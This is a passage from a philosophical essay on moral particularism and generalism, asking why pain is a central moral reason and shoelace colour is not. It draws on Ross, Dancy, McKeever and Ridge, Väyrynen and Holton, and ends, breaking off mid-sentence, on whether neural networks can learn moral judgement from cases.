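Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, describes pluralists like Ross as believing that several properties matter for their own sake, and that each has its own pro tanto principle. On this view, the list of such properties sharply separates central features from peripheral ones. Hurting someone is on the list, so it always counts against an act. Shoelace colour can matter only indirectly, through something on the list.

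Ross says much less about why these seven are on the list. He expected critics to call the list unsystematic, and replied that he did not claim it was final and that it set out what we find when we reflect on our moral convictions. He also thought the principles were self-evident to a mature mind, much as the axioms of geometry are. Self-evidence may explain how we know that injuring people matters, but not why it matters.

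Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), suggests that Ross may have slightly more to offer. Ross seems to think that injuring someone is intrinsically a reason against an act, that is, a reason solely because of what injuring is. If that "because" is explanatory, the duty has an explanation, though not a deeper one that refers to anything else. But this doesn't tell us what it is about injuring that makes it a reason, and a particularist who thinks that pain is by its nature a default reason can give an equally limited explanation.

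Philosophers also disagree about whether principles explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gideon Rosen and David Enoch think a moral principle is part of what makes a particular act wrong, much as a law, together with what someone did, makes the act illegal. Berker thinks that the non-moral facts alone make the act wrong, and that principles only refer to those facts. If he is right, the injury completely explains why a kick was wrong, without Ross's principle about injuries.

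### Cruelty and kindness

Crisp, McNaughton and Rawling look for the central features among thick concepts instead. According to Cullity, in Cullity and Holton, Crisp notices that in the particularists' own examples we can usually explain why a feature's valence changes by naming a virtue or vice. Doing what you enjoy is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel. Some lies are dishonest and others are not. Breaking the law can be unjust, but justice can also require it. Crisp concludes that cruelty, dishonesty and injustice give us our ultimate reasons, and that these never change their valence. On this view, for example, causing pain counts against an act when it makes the act cruel.

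Dancy replies that cruelty can change its valence too, because a cruel response is sometimes what a situation calls for. Kirchin elaborates that someone who has made other people suffer may have to feel exactly what they felt before a lesson has any effect on her, and that we might then approve of the cruelty itself. A generalist could answer, much as Strahovnik did about telling a friend a painful truth, that this may not be cruelty at all. The disagreement is hard to settle because people who approve of the treatment will tend to stop calling it cruel.

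Kirchin thinks that a few successful counterexamples would not do generalists much damage. They could say that only the most significant thick features have a fixed valence, or that thick features overwhelmingly count in one direction, with occasional exceptions. According to Väyrynen's 2023 survey, some particularists even accept that cruelty always counts against an act, and limit their holism to non-moral features.

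McNaughton and Rawling think that cruelty always counts against an act, and that this is part of the concept of cruelty. If they are right, anyone who doubts that cruelty matters has misunderstood the word, which in one sense explains why it matters. But this may not explain much. Väyrynen points out that if "murder" means wrongful killing, nobody needs to deny that murder is always wrong, because the claim is uninformative. If "cruel" works in the same way, we still have to find out which ways of causing pain are cruel.

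A concept can also have condemnation built into it without picking out anything important. "Unladylike" both describes and condemns, but someone who rejects the ideal behind the word will not agree that laughing loudly matters morally. If the people of a village invented a similar word for anyone who wears red laces, laces would not become central to morality. So something other than the structure of the concept has to show that cruelty deserves its central place. The obvious candidate is what cruelty does to its victims, and that explanation relies on pain again.

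### "That's it" and default principles

Other philosophers have designed principles that leave room for pain to change its valence. Holton, who still counts himself a particularist, begins with the argument that for any principle, we can think of some further fact that would reverse the verdict. He replies that we need not worry about facts that do not obtain. His principles therefore contain a clause that rules out anything else of relevance. Applied to pain, the principle is:

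*For every act x: if x causes pain and that's it, you should not do x.*

To reach a verdict, we need two more premises, that this act causes pain and that "that's it" is true. Holton defines "that's it" as the claim that no true moral principle and set of true non-moral facts supersede those in the argument. One argument supersedes another when its facts entail the other's facts but not the reverse, and their conclusions are incompatible. Suppose the act is a vaccination. "It causes pain, it protects a child from a serious illness, and that's it, so you may do it" supersedes the simpler argument against causing pain. The simpler argument is still valid, but its premise "that's it" is false, so it doesn't show that the vaccination is wrong.

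Holton thinks every true verdict follows from some principle of this kind, but no finite set of such principles yields all the true verdicts. He compares ethics with arithmetic. Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms captures all the truths of arithmetic, yet nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is arbitrary.

Holton discusses a technical problem that bears on flatness. It arises for absurd principles, such as the principle that if an act causes pain and that's it, you *should* do it. Refuting this principle requires a painful act that you should not do and about which nothing else is relevant. But for any such act there is a rival argument: it causes pain, grass is green, and that's it, so you should not do it. The rival adds a fact and reaches the opposite conclusion, so it supersedes the absurd argument and makes "that's it" false there. The same reasoning applies to every other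 painful act, so the absurd principle comes out true because no act ever meets its condition.

Holton denies that the version with the grass is a moral principle, since a moral principle should contain nothing unnecessary. He admits that it isn't obvious how to work out the details. His remedy seems right, but to apply it we must already know that the colour of grass is unnecessary and the pain is not. That is the difference the critics want explained, and Holton says in a footnote that he is not offering an account of moral explanation.

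McKeever and Ridge's default principles distinguish between cancelling a reason and outweighing it. In the form that Strahovnik quotes, with pain as the feature, the principle is:

*For every act x: if (i) x causes pain, (ii) no other feature of the situation explains why this is not a moral reason against x, and (iii) the reasons in favour of x, taken together, do not outweigh it, then x is wrong because it causes pain.*

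The pain of a marathon does not meet condition (ii), and the pain of a vaccination does not meet condition (iii). Kicking a stranger meets all the conditions, so it is wrong.

McKeever and Ridge derive these principles from moral knowledge, which particularists agree we have. If you know that the kick was wrong because it hurt, then nothing cancelled or outweighed the pain, and any other act that meets the same conditions will be wrong too. Leibowitz doubts that this produces a real moral principle. He thinks it amounts to little more than the claim that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, which particularists accept. He compares it to putting all the right acts into a group and saying that every act in the group is right, which is true without exception but doesn't explain why any of them is right.

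A more specific problem arises if we replace "causes pain" with "is done in red laces". On an ordinary day, the colour of your laces is no reason against doing anything. McKeever and Ridge treat the lack of an enabler as a defeater, so they should allow us to explain this by the lack of any strange background story. But then ordinary days do not satisfy (ii), and the principle about laces is as free of counterexamples as the principle about pain. We could insist instead that there is nothing to explain, because laces are not the sort of thing that matters. That makes the principle about laces false, as it should be, but only because we have assumed the difference between laces and pain. McKeever and Ridge also deny that shoelace colour can be a reason at all. If so, that denial, rather than the form of their principles, keeps their landscape from being flat.

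### The basis that makes a feature count

Väyrynen's hedged principles are more ambitious. When the fact that something is a lie is a reason not to say it, he thinks we can sensibly ask why. He calls whatever answers this question the reason's normative basis. His general schema is that any x that is G is M, provided that x has the designated normative basis of G's contribution to M. For pain, this becomes:

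*An act's causing pain is always a moral reason against it, provided that the act has the property because of which causing pain is a moral reason against acts.*

Väyrynen leaves it to moral theorists to identify the property. He illustrates this with two simple theories of lying. On one, the fact that an act is a lie counts against it because lying weakens the useful practice of trusting what people say. A lie in Diplomacy is then harmless unless it makes the players trust one another less after the game. On the other, the fact that an act is a lie counts against it because we owe the hearer the truth, which Diplomacy players arguably do not owe one another. Supporters of the two theories can accept the same hedged principle about lying but disagree about which lies are exceptions.

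Strahovnik's example of a basis for causing pain is that the act fails to show the concern or respect that persons merit. Kicking a stranger fails to show it, while running a marathon does not. (As it stands, this covers only persons, so it would need widening to explain what is wrong with hurting a cat.)

The presence of a single property therefore explains why pain counts when it does, and its absence explains why pain doesn't count in exceptional cases. "That's it" and default principles leave room for exceptions but do not explain why athletic pain is an exception and the pain of a kick on a Tuesday isn't. Väyrynen can also handle exceptions to exceptions. Threats normally stop a promise from counting, but if someone threatens a would-be murderer until he promises not to kill, the promise may well bind him. A list of defeaters would need a new clause for this case, whereas Väyrynen asks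 only whether the promise still has whatever makes promises count.

Generalists can explain why a feature counts as a reason without treating that explanation as a further reason. A Kantian can say that an act is wrong because it is a lie, and that the conflict with Kant's supreme principle only explains why being a lie counts. This helps with the flatness objection, because pain can be a reason in its own right even if something else explains why it is one.

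Lance and Little understand exceptions as departures from privileged conditions, but Väyrynen thinks we can also ask why a feature counts in the standard case. In his 2023 survey, he uses the example of a policy that is bad because it increases inequality. One can coherently ask why inequality is morally relevant. Perhaps it is bad because it is unfair, which would also explain why it is not bad when people have less through their own choice.

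Väyrynen's schema also fits shoelaces, however. In the example of the kidnapper who insists on red laces, their colour is arguably a reason to wear them, and what makes it a reason is that wearing them would free the hostage. "Being red is always a reason to wear laces, provided that wearing them has the property that makes it a reason" is therefore true in the same way as the principle about pain. The difference is that hurting people is closely connected with treating them badly, while red laces are connected with freeing someone only within the kidnapper's scheme. This difference is a promising account of centrality, but it comes from a theory of why pain matters, not from the hedge.

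### How a default rule loses

The philosopher and logician John Horty has developed a logic of default rules that lets us check step by step how principles interact. A default rule leads from a fact to a conclusion about what to do, and some rules are stronger than others. Knoks adapts Horty's models in *Moral Principles* to compare different kinds of moral principle.

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to vaccinate a child. There are two relevant facts, that the injection will hurt and that it will protect the child. Rule 1 leads from "it will hurt" to "don't inject". Rule 2 leads from "it will protect the child" to "inject", and is the stronger rule in this case. The derivation goes as follows:

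1. The facts include the starting point of each rule, so they trigger both.
2. The nurse cannot both inject and not inject, so the rules are contrary.
3. Rule 2 is at least as strong as Rule 1, so it outweighs Rule 1.
4. Only Rule 2 is left, so the nurse ought to inject.

In this model, a fact is a reason for a conclusion whenever it triggers a rule that supports that conclusion. The pain is therefore still a reason against giving the injection, even though the nurse should give it.

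Exclusion can defeat a rule even when no stronger rule opposes it. Suppose Rule 3 leads from "it hurts" to "stop running", unless the pain is part of an athletic achievement. In the last miles of a marathon, the pain triggers Rule 3, but the exception also holds and undercuts the rule, so it does not follow that the runner ought to stop. The pain is not even a reason to stop, because in the model for rules of this kind, a fact is a reason only if its rule is not undercut. Knoks's own examples are the drowning child and the promise made under threat.

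We could reach the same verdict without ranking Rules 1 and 2 by adding a hedge to Rule 1, "unless the injection will protect the child". Knoks proves that every model with ranked pro tanto principles, of the kind Ross favoured, has an equivalent model with hedged principles, in which the same facts are reasons and the same conclusions follow.

So the form of a principle probably doesn't explain why pain is central. If we replace "the injection will hurt" with "the nurse's laces are red", every step of the first derivation still works. The logic shows how a rule about pain works, but we have to choose the rules ourselves.

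### The argument from practical wisdom

McKeever and Ridge go beyond default principles and argue that we can replace the open clauses with a complete list of what can matter. If there is such a list, pain is presumably on it and, in their view, shoelace colour is not.

McKeever and Ridge's argument begins with a person of practical wisdom, who can tell right from wrong in a wide range of situations. Leibowitz (2014) sets out and criticises this argument in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*. To judge reliably, the wise person must be sensitive to everything relevant, including enablers, defeaters and whatever makes a reason stronger or weaker. McKeever and Ridge think the best explanation is that she already knows every kind of consideration that could matter and how they all interact. Since she is human, she could know this only if it were captured by a finite and manageable number of principles.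 They imagine Wanda, a wise person who visits an entirely alien culture, and think she could judge its practices if she knew all the non-moral facts. This makes sense if she arrives with a complete set of principles.

Leibowitz replies that wisdom could be a skill. An off-road motorcyclist who has practised on one kind of terrain will cope with slightly different terrain, and will probably learn faster than a beginner on completely new terrain. But she would still need practice there, and Wanda might too. Leibowitz imagines another woman, Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda at home and in similar places but cannot form moral judgements in a radically alien place. It is far from obvious that Wendy lacks wisdom.

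He also points out that most of us do not have a complete list. If moral knowledge requires one, all we know about right and wrong is what wiser people tell us. If it does not, wise people may simply be better at whatever the rest of us do. McKeever and Ridge might answer that the list is only a reconstruction of how wise people judge, not a description of their actual thinking. But an explanation has to be true, and a list that wise people do not have cannot explain their moral knowledge.

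A review of McKeever and Ridge's *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related difficulty. McKeever and Ridge distrust Dancy's idea that a virtuous person brings to a new case only a "contentless ability to discern what matters". Yet they want people to revise their principles when new considerations come up. If people can do this without further principles, they have an ability much like the one McKeever and Ridge distrust.

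Leibowitz's most convincing example is danger. We can see that an act is dangerous without a list of everything that could make an act dangerous, or a principle from which to deduce it. We also know to look at the traffic before the colour of the cars. So a person can know which features are central to a subject without a complete list of the relevant ones. Väyrynen adds that McKeever and Ridge need to say more about why limits on what we can know should limit how complex morality is. Even if their argument shows that some finite list of relevant features exists, it doesn't explain why pain is on it.

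### Whether generalists are any better placed

This allows particularists to raise the same objection against generalists. If Ross cannot say why his list contains these duties and no others, he seems no better placed than a particularist who calls centrality a brute fact. Kirchin excuses both sides from giving that explanation, so neither gains an advantage there. Ross's claim is still clearer than Dancy's, though it may be no better explained. Ross holds that injuring someone always counts against an act, and a single convincing counterexample would refute that. Dancy's claim that pain counts by default depends on a distinction between enablers and absent defeaters that he has not managed to draw.

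Utilitarians explain the importance of promises, gratitude and justice by their effects on happiness, which reduces the list of unexplained features from seven to one. But breaking a promise then matters only indirectly, as wearing the wrong shoelaces might, although many critics of particularism regard promising as a central feature. Utilitarians who stop here also still have to take it for granted that happiness matters.

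Some go further and hold that being a moral reason is the same thing as promoting well-being. Väyrynen uses this view to show that an explanation can end without leaving a brute fact. If the view is true, asking why well-being counts is like asking why water contains hydrogen. The view escapes the return objection, but it is very controversial. G. E. Moore argued that for any non-moral description of a thing, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. His argument may not refute a utilitarian who presents the identity as a discovery rather than a definition, but she would still need to show that the identity holds.

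Kantians can offer a different explanation. On some readings of Kant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, the moral law is part of what it is to be a rational agent. Anyone able to ask why respect for persons matters would then already be committed to it. That could explain why deception and coercion are central. The explanation works less well for pain, because animals feel pain whether or not they are rational agents. The claim about agency is also at least as disputed as the claim that we should not hurt people.

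Väyrynen's hedged principles work best for lying, promising and inequality, where it is natural to look for something deeper that makes the feature count. But we can then ask why the deeper thing matters. He denies that this leads to an infinite regress, since a feature can be its own basis. But unless a reduction or an argument about agency supports that claim, we are left with roughly Ross's view, on which some features matter without further explanation. Väyrynen also allows that some reasons may have no basis, and his account might not apply to those.

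Particularists can accept much of this. Väyrynen points out that they do not usually deny that moral facts have explanations, so they can accept normative bases without accepting any principles. He even allows that a basis may have exceptions. Lying may count against an act because it undermines the hearer's autonomy, but a hearer might deserve to have her autonomy undermined in that way. A particularist could therefore say that pain is central because causing it normally shows a lack of concern for the person who suffers it, and add that a lack of concern may sometimes not count against an act. She would then have to explain why concern for people is central, as would a generalist who gives the same basis for pain.

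## Whether centrality belongs to the feature or to the world we live in

Both sides can explain the importance of pain in much the same way, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. They disagree about whether a peripheral feature such as shoelace colour can ever itself be a reason, and about whether pain would still be central in a world very unlike ours.

### Looking for an example

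McKeever and Ridge complain that particularists keep suggesting that shoelace colour can be a reason but never describe a case in which it is one. They wonder whether there has been "a bit too much loose talk about shoelace colour". They suspect that nobody offers an example because a generalist could always reply that the reason is the colour's consequences, not the colour itself.

Their own view is that shoelace colour can never be a primary reason. They do not define the term, but the natural reading is that a primary reason counts in its own right, while a secondary reason counts only because of some other reason. This distinction is close to the one between direct and indirect relevance, but it applies only to reasons, not to enablers or defeaters.

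Suppose that a gang attacks anyone who wears red laces in its part of town. Sam is about to walk through it in red laces, and you could lend him some black ones. Everyone agrees that Sam should change his laces, but there are three ways to describe why:

- The harm is the reason. The gang will beat Sam up if he keeps his laces on, and their colour only explains why it would.
- The colour is the reason, and the threat enables it. Sam should change his laces because they are red, which would not count against wearing them if the gang did not exist.
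- The colour is a reason, but only derivatively. It counts against wearing the laces because the beating does.

The verdict is the same on all three descriptions, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Imagining different facts does not help either, because someone who held any of the three views could still give the right answer if the gang left town or came to dislike green laces instead. Rival descriptions can fit every case equally well, which was also the difficulty for the collapse argument about enablers and defeaters.

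It is more useful to count Sam's reasons. If the colour were a reason in addition to the beating, every harm would count at least twice, once for itself and once for whatever led to it, which can't be right. So anyone who thinks that the colour is the reason and the threat only enables it has to deny that the threatened beating is also a reason. But an enabler does not itself favour anything, whereas the prospect of a beating is clearly a reason. A particularist might say that the enabler is the gang's dislike of red, not the beating. The beating would still be a reason, though, and the colour would still add nothing to it.

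McKeever and Ridge think the reason to tell a lie in Contraband, a game Dancy uses as an example, is that it will help the player win or make the game more fun, since not every lie does. They think the same of bluffing in poker. Sam's reason to change his laces similarly depends on the beating, not on their colour. He has no reason to change red laces if his trousers hide them completely, but he does have a reason to change orange laces that look red under the street lamps.

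That leaves the harm description and the derivative one, which may differ only in how broadly they use the word "reason". McKeever and Ridge could accept either.

Particularists might do better with a case where the colour matters without causing anything. Suppose Sam's sister wears red laces to their father's funeral because red was his favourite colour. Wearing red is itself the tribute, so a generalist cannot explain the colour's importance by its consequences. The generalist can still say that the tribute is the reason, and that green laces would have done just as well if their father had loved green.

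If this reply treats a feature as secondary whenever something explains why it counts, then pain may be secondary too, since a generalist like Crisp similarly says that pain counts against an act when it makes the act cruel. A better criterion is that a feature is secondary when the thing that explains why it counts is also a reason for or against the same act. The beating and the tribute both meet this criterion. Kant's supreme principle does not, because it is not a further reason to weigh against a lie. On this criterion, pain is a primary reason unless Crisp is right about cruelty.

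The red laces point to a general problem with Little's remark that any feature can matter, given a rich enough story. The details that make a feature matter tend to be better candidates for the reason than the feature itself. We need to know about the gang or the dead father to see why the colour should matter, but once we know about them, we no longer need to treat the colour as a reason in its own right.

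To answer McKeever and Ridge, a particularist needs a case in which we can see that the colour counts, and in which nothing that helps us see this is itself a reason for or against the same act. It is easy to find such a case for pain. If you have a headache, that is a reason to take an aspirin, and we can see this without knowing anything else that counts in favour of taking one. So the demand does not seem unfair, even though a determined generalist can redescribe almost any example.

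The lack of an example does not prove that none is possible. McKeever and Ridge say "never", which covers every possible situation, but they leave the full defence of their view for later. If they are right, pain and shoelace colour differ deeply in every possible world, because only pain can be a primary reason. But pleasure can also be a primary reason, so this difference would not explain why pain normally counts against an act and pleasure in favour of it. McKeever and Ridge suggest looking at how people talk to explain that.

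### What speakers can take for granted

In McKeever and Ridge's example, Sally's friends ask her why Harry is upset, and she answers that he ran into Helen today. This is a good explanation because her friends all know that Harry recently went through a bitter divorce from Helen, and know that the others know it. Moral explanations leave things out in the same way. If someone asks why it would be wrong to invite Helen to a party, Sally can say that it would upset Harry. She does not have to add that inviting Helen is not the only way to stop a terrorist attack.

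McKeever and Ridge use this to give a conversational account of default reasons, which they call the pragmatic reading. A feature is a default reason in a conversation if the participants would assume that it counts a certain way unless someone explained why the case was different. Pain is a default reason in most conversations because it almost always counts against an act, and this is common knowledge. The speakers need not be atomists. They may agree that pain can count in favour of what happens in a sadomasochists' playroom, but they know that such settings are rare, so nobody describing an ordinary injury has to mention that it happened somewhere else.

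This account does not depend on distinguishing enablers from absent defeaters, so the collapse argument does not threaten it. It also explains why we want to hear more when someone cites shoelace colour as a reason. But on this account, whether a feature is a default reason depends on local conditions. McKeever and Ridge accept that if shoelace colour typically gave people a reason, and everyone knew this, it would be a default reason too.

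The gang's part of town is a small version of such a world. If a neighbour asks Sam why he is changing his laces, "they're red" is a complete answer, though it would baffle a visitor. McKeever and Ridge think that any embarrassment here comes from the particularists' belief that shoelace colour can be a reason at all. That seems only half right, because Sam's neighbours can take the colour for granted even if it is only a secondary reason, and generalists can accept that it is one. So a generalist who identified central features with conversational defaults would also have to call red laces central in that part of town. She can avoid this by appealing to primary reasons instead, but then she is not using the conversational account to distinguish laces from pain.

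Thomas doubts that speakers can take even the moral relevance of pain for granted. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, reports Thomas's example of people who know that animals may suffer in zoos but think it permissible to keep them there. Thomas says we would still have to explain to these people why inflicting such pain is wrong. But they may want that explanation even if they already accept that the animals' pain counts against caging them, perhaps because they think the benefits of zoos outweigh it.

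### Crab-like athletes and a world of sadists

McKeever and Ridge imagine two worlds in which the usual facts about pain and pleasure are different. They adapt the first from an example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its inhabitants are rational, crab-like creatures whose tough shells make them very hard to hurt from outside. They often feel pain when they exert themselves in athletic competition, and most of their pain is of this kind. If athletic pain counts in favour of an activity, as many particularists think, then someone in this world who learned that an activity would hurt would usually be right to infer a reason for doing it and wrong to infer a reason against it.

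In the other world, most pleasure is sadistic, so if particularists are right about sadism, most pleasure there gives nobody a reason to promote it. But sadists might not realise that their pleasures fail to count. McKeever and Ridge therefore suggest imagining a species in which most individuals cannot feel pleasure, and the few who can are capable only of sadistic pleasure. It could then be common knowledge that pleasure does not usually count in favour of anything.

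The table compares the two worlds under different views. Apart from those for the conversational account, most entries are inferences from what each philosopher says elsewhere.

| View | Pain among the crab-like creatures | Pleasure where most of it is sadistic |
|---|---|---|
| McKeever and Ridge's conversational account | Not a default reason against an act | Not a default reason in favour |
| Dancy | Still a default reason against an act, but usually switched off | Still a default reason in favour, but usually switched off |
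| Lance and Little | Still counts against an act in privileged conditions | Still counts in favour in privileged conditions, if it has a standard valence |
| Hicks's minimal particularist | Has no deep standing to lose, but plays a different role in their lives | The same |

McKeever and Ridge use the crab-like creatures to illustrate Lance and Little's view that privileged conditions need not be common. In the creatures' world, pain usually counts in favour of an act and rarely against it, but on this view it still counts against an act in privileged conditions.

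Sukristiono uses the same world against Lance and Little. He argues that the creatures might treat athletic competition as the privileged setting for pain and the rare injury from outside as the exception. If so, our choice of privileged conditions depends on contingent facts about human biology and psychology. This extends Tsu's argument that people from a flooded Atlantis could treat wet matches as the standard case.

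Whether the objection succeeds depends on what pain feels like to the creatures. If they find it as unpleasant as we do, they cannot simply swap the standard case and the exception. Enduring pain is an achievement for them only because pain is hard to bear, but they could understand what is bad about a cracked shell without knowing about sport. If they do not mind the sensation, Sukristiono has a better case, but then it is doubtful that they are in pain.

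The unpleasantness of pain could also support a stronger view than Lance and Little's. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) argues that a severely painful experience gives the person having it evidence that it is bad in some way. He thinks such experiences are unpleasant in themselves, and that their importance does not derive from surrounding motives or attitudes. He extends the claim to all unpleasant experiences, which would include those of the crab-like athletes. On his view, their pain is still bad in some way, however much the achievement is worth. A holist could accept that the pain is bad for the athlete and still deny that it is a reason against competing, but she would have to explain why its badness gives no such reason.

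The sadistic world helps McKeever and Ridge less than it seems to. They expect its inhabitants to lack the intuition that pleasure counts in favour of an act by default, and perhaps to have the opposite one. But McKeever and Ridge themselves suggest, when discussing Lance and Little, that to understand how pleasure can count in favour of an act, one may need only to know what pleasure is like. Most people in the sadistic world have never felt pleasure, and the sadists know only one kind, so we would not normally consult any of them about its value.

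It may also be a mistake to ask about pleasure in general. In *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, Peter Levine argues against isolating "pleasure" as a general moral concept, because pleasure in watching someone else's pain is bad even if it makes no difference to the sufferer. If he is right, the important category might be something like innocent enjoyment. This would be much rarer in the sadistic world but just as good as it is here, so its standing would not depend on the world. This view is closer to generalism, since a category narrow enough to keep its standing everywhere might always count the same way.

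### What could settle the question

Ideally, we would remove a feature from its surroundings and see whether it still mattered morally. Tsu argues that this is impossible for lying, because morality has no laboratory. Biologists can put fish eggs in a tank without predators or poison, and the eggs are still fish eggs. But if we take away the liar, her motive, the person she lies to and the consequences, no lie is left to examine.

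If one of the crab-like creatures has a headache that has nothing to do with sport, and nothing else depends on it, the creature surely has a reason to take a remedy, just as you would. Another creature that heard only that its friend was in pain might assume that training had gone well. Once it knew the whole story, it would presumably see why the pain was a reason to take a remedy. Listeners in the two worlds therefore make different assumptions when they know very little, but perhaps they would agree once they knew everything.

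This does not yet distinguish pain from red laces, because a visitor who hears the whole story about the gang will also agree that Sam should change his laces. But the importance of the laces' colour depends on another reason in the story, the beating, while the importance of the headache doesn't depend on any other reason. So to find out whether pain is central in every world, we have to return to the distinction between primary and secondary reasons. Even if pain is a primary reason in every world, how often it counts and whether people can take it for granted may vary.

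A defender of the local view could resist this by describing a creature that finds pain just as unpleasant as we do but has no reason to avoid it, even outside contexts such as sport or punishment. That would be good evidence that the importance of pain depends on something outside the pain itself, but neither of McKeever and Ridge's worlds contains such a creature.

Tuck would instead distinguish central features from peripheral ones by saying that some matter often and others rarely. He prefers this to other pairings he considers, such as features that always matter and features that never do. If he means how often they matter in actual life, pain would by definition no longer be central among the crab-like creatures. But he describes the difference in terms of degrees of possibility, so he may mean how often a feature matters across all possible situations, which there is no obvious way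 to count.

Sukristiono locates centrality in a moral system. He thinks some facts have moral significance of their own because we evaluate them within a system we treat as authoritative. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Tristram McPherson, morality requires you to stay and help someone, while prudence favors taking the money and running. If you treat morality as authoritative, your choice between them is not arbitrary. But Sukristiono accepts that two people who both treat morality as authoritative can still choose different acts, because they hold different moral theories. So morality's authority does not explain why a moral system should make pain central and not laces. If the crab-like creatures could have an equally authoritative system that treated pain differently, centrality would be local.

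All these arguments rely on intuitions about cases. Tuck notes that much of the debate does too, and that we are always free to reject an intuition a philosopher offers us. He uses Kevin DeLapp's term "metaethical correspondentism" for treating ordinary moral thought as the data that a theory has to fit. But all our data come from people who live in this world, and they will find pain central whether it is central in every world or only in this one.

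Intuitions about imagined worlds are more useful, because they can show us what our views commit us to. Someone who thinks that pain is central only because it often counts against an act must accept that it is not central among the crab-like creatures. If she cannot accept this, she has a reason to change her view. McKeever and Ridge go further, arguing that we should not take our intuitions about default reasons to reveal something deep about pain or pleasure, because those intuitions would probably be different in other circumstances. This is a good reason not to rely on the intuitions alone, but it does not show that what matters would change along with them. For example, people who had met only tame tigers would probably believe, wrongly, that tigers were safe.

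The answer may also differ from one central feature to another. Critics of particularism usually list promising alongside pain, but a natural explanation of why a broken promise matters is that someone was relying on it. If letting that person down is the real reason against breaking the promise, then promising is a secondary reason, like the colour of Sam's laces, and matters only in worlds where people rely on one another's word. Promising is central in its own right only if Ross is correct that we owe it to people to keep our promises, apart from the harm we do by breaking them.

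## Whether what matters can be learned from cases alone

A view about what makes acts right does not by itself settle how a person or a machine should decide what to do. A utilitarian might train a machine on cases people have already judged, because she thinks it would make fewer mistakes than if it calculated happiness. A particularist might give one a few simple rules, because it is easier to check whether the machine has followed them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi 2020) is therefore too quick to equate generalism with programming a moral theory into a machine, and particularism with letting the machine learn.

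How people learn still matters to the dispute, because Dancy's later position concerns moral thought and judgement as well as what makes acts right. That position would be hard to defend if nobody could learn to judge without picking up principles. Learning also raises the flatness objection in a practical form. When a father scolds his daughter for pulling the cat's tail, she has to work out that he objects to the cat's pain, not to her red shoelaces or to her doing it on a Tuesday.

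### The argument from a shared pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that nobody could learn moral terms if right acts had nothing in common. Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, starts from how our moral judgements change with descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds, but we return to our first opinion when we hear that many more people died as a result.

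As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two possible worlds that are exactly alike in their natural features are also alike morally.
2. Suppose we describe every possible right act in complete natural detail, including everything about the world it happens in. Call these descriptions N1, N2, N3 and so on, and let N mean "N1 or N2 or N3 or …". Then it is true of every act x that if x is N, x is right.
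3. The descriptions may be infinite in number, so nobody could learn them one at a time. But we learn the word "right" from a limited number of acts and can then apply it to new ones.
4. We could do this only if the acts that N covers have something in common, which we pick up from the examples.
5. A true statement that connects this common feature with rightness is an absolute moral principle.

Particularists can accept the first two steps, because the conditional in step 2 is only an enormous list. The threat to their view comes from the fourth step. They could answer that right acts have only their rightness in common, but that would not explain how a beginner learns the word "right", since she cannot yet tell which acts are right.

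If the argument succeeds, it also helps with flatness. The pattern would presumably involve pain and not shoelaces, so anyone who had learned it would know what to look for. But the argument does not show that the pattern is simple enough to state. People can tell at a glance whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, so they must be responding to some pattern, but few could say what it is. Hicks's minimal particularist, who thinks no finite description guarantees that an act is right, could also reply that a finite brain learns only an approximation. That would explain why even competent people make mistakes in unusual cases.

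### Dancy's reply from prototypes

Dancy's reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, appeared in 1999, a year before the argument it answers was published. He is willing to suppose that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must therefore be alike in a way that only a generalist can accept.

Dancy appeals to the prototype theory of concepts, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. On this theory, we learn the word "bird" by picking up features typical of birds, such as flight, feathers and wings. Penguins cannot fly and some chicks have no feathers, but we count them as birds because they have enough of the typical features. In the same way, he thinks, we could learn what is typical of right acts and recognise an untypical one because it has enough in common with the others.

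Biologists can say that all birds have a common ancestry, but people could use the word "bird" perfectly well before anyone knew this. That supports Dancy's point about learning, because it shows that we can master a word without learning what unites the things it applies to. But mastering a word in this way does not show that nothing unites them.

But a simple prototype suits generalists better than it suits Dancy. Having wings always counts towards something being a bird, even though bats have wings too. If "wrong" worked like this, causing pain would always count towards an act being wrong, and other features could only outweigh it, which is close to Ross's view. Dancy needs a way of learning that allows the same feature to count in opposite directions in different settings.

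Prototypes can explain why pain seems central, since pain is typical of wrong acts and red laces are not. But what a learner finds typical depends on her examples. A child who grew up at an Antarctic research station might think of penguins as the standard bird, and one of McKeever and Ridge's crab-like athletes might think of pain as typical of worthwhile activities. So prototypes can explain how people come to expect pain to matter, but not why it would matter in worlds unlike theirs.

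Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a procedure adjusts the strengths a little whenever the network's answer is wrong, and nobody writes in a rule for finding the right answer. In Horty's logic, by contrast, we have to choose the rules ourselves. A network with "hidden" units between its input and output can learn that a feature counts one way in some combinations and the other way in others, which a simple tally of typical features cannot do.

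Paul Churchland makes a related case for networks in *Rules*. He argues that if our moral knowledge consisted of a vast stock of rules, no creature could find and apply the relevant ones in the time it has.

### Jack, Jill and the Moral Case Classifier

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, has tested Dancy's suggestion in a series of papers. He wants to understand human moral reasoning rather than to build robots for nurseries or battlefields, as he explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011). Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, divides the suggestion into two claims. The first is that a network could generalise from the cases it has learned to new ones. The second is that it could do so without general principles of any kind. (The procedure for adjusting the connections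 is a general rule, but not a moral one.)

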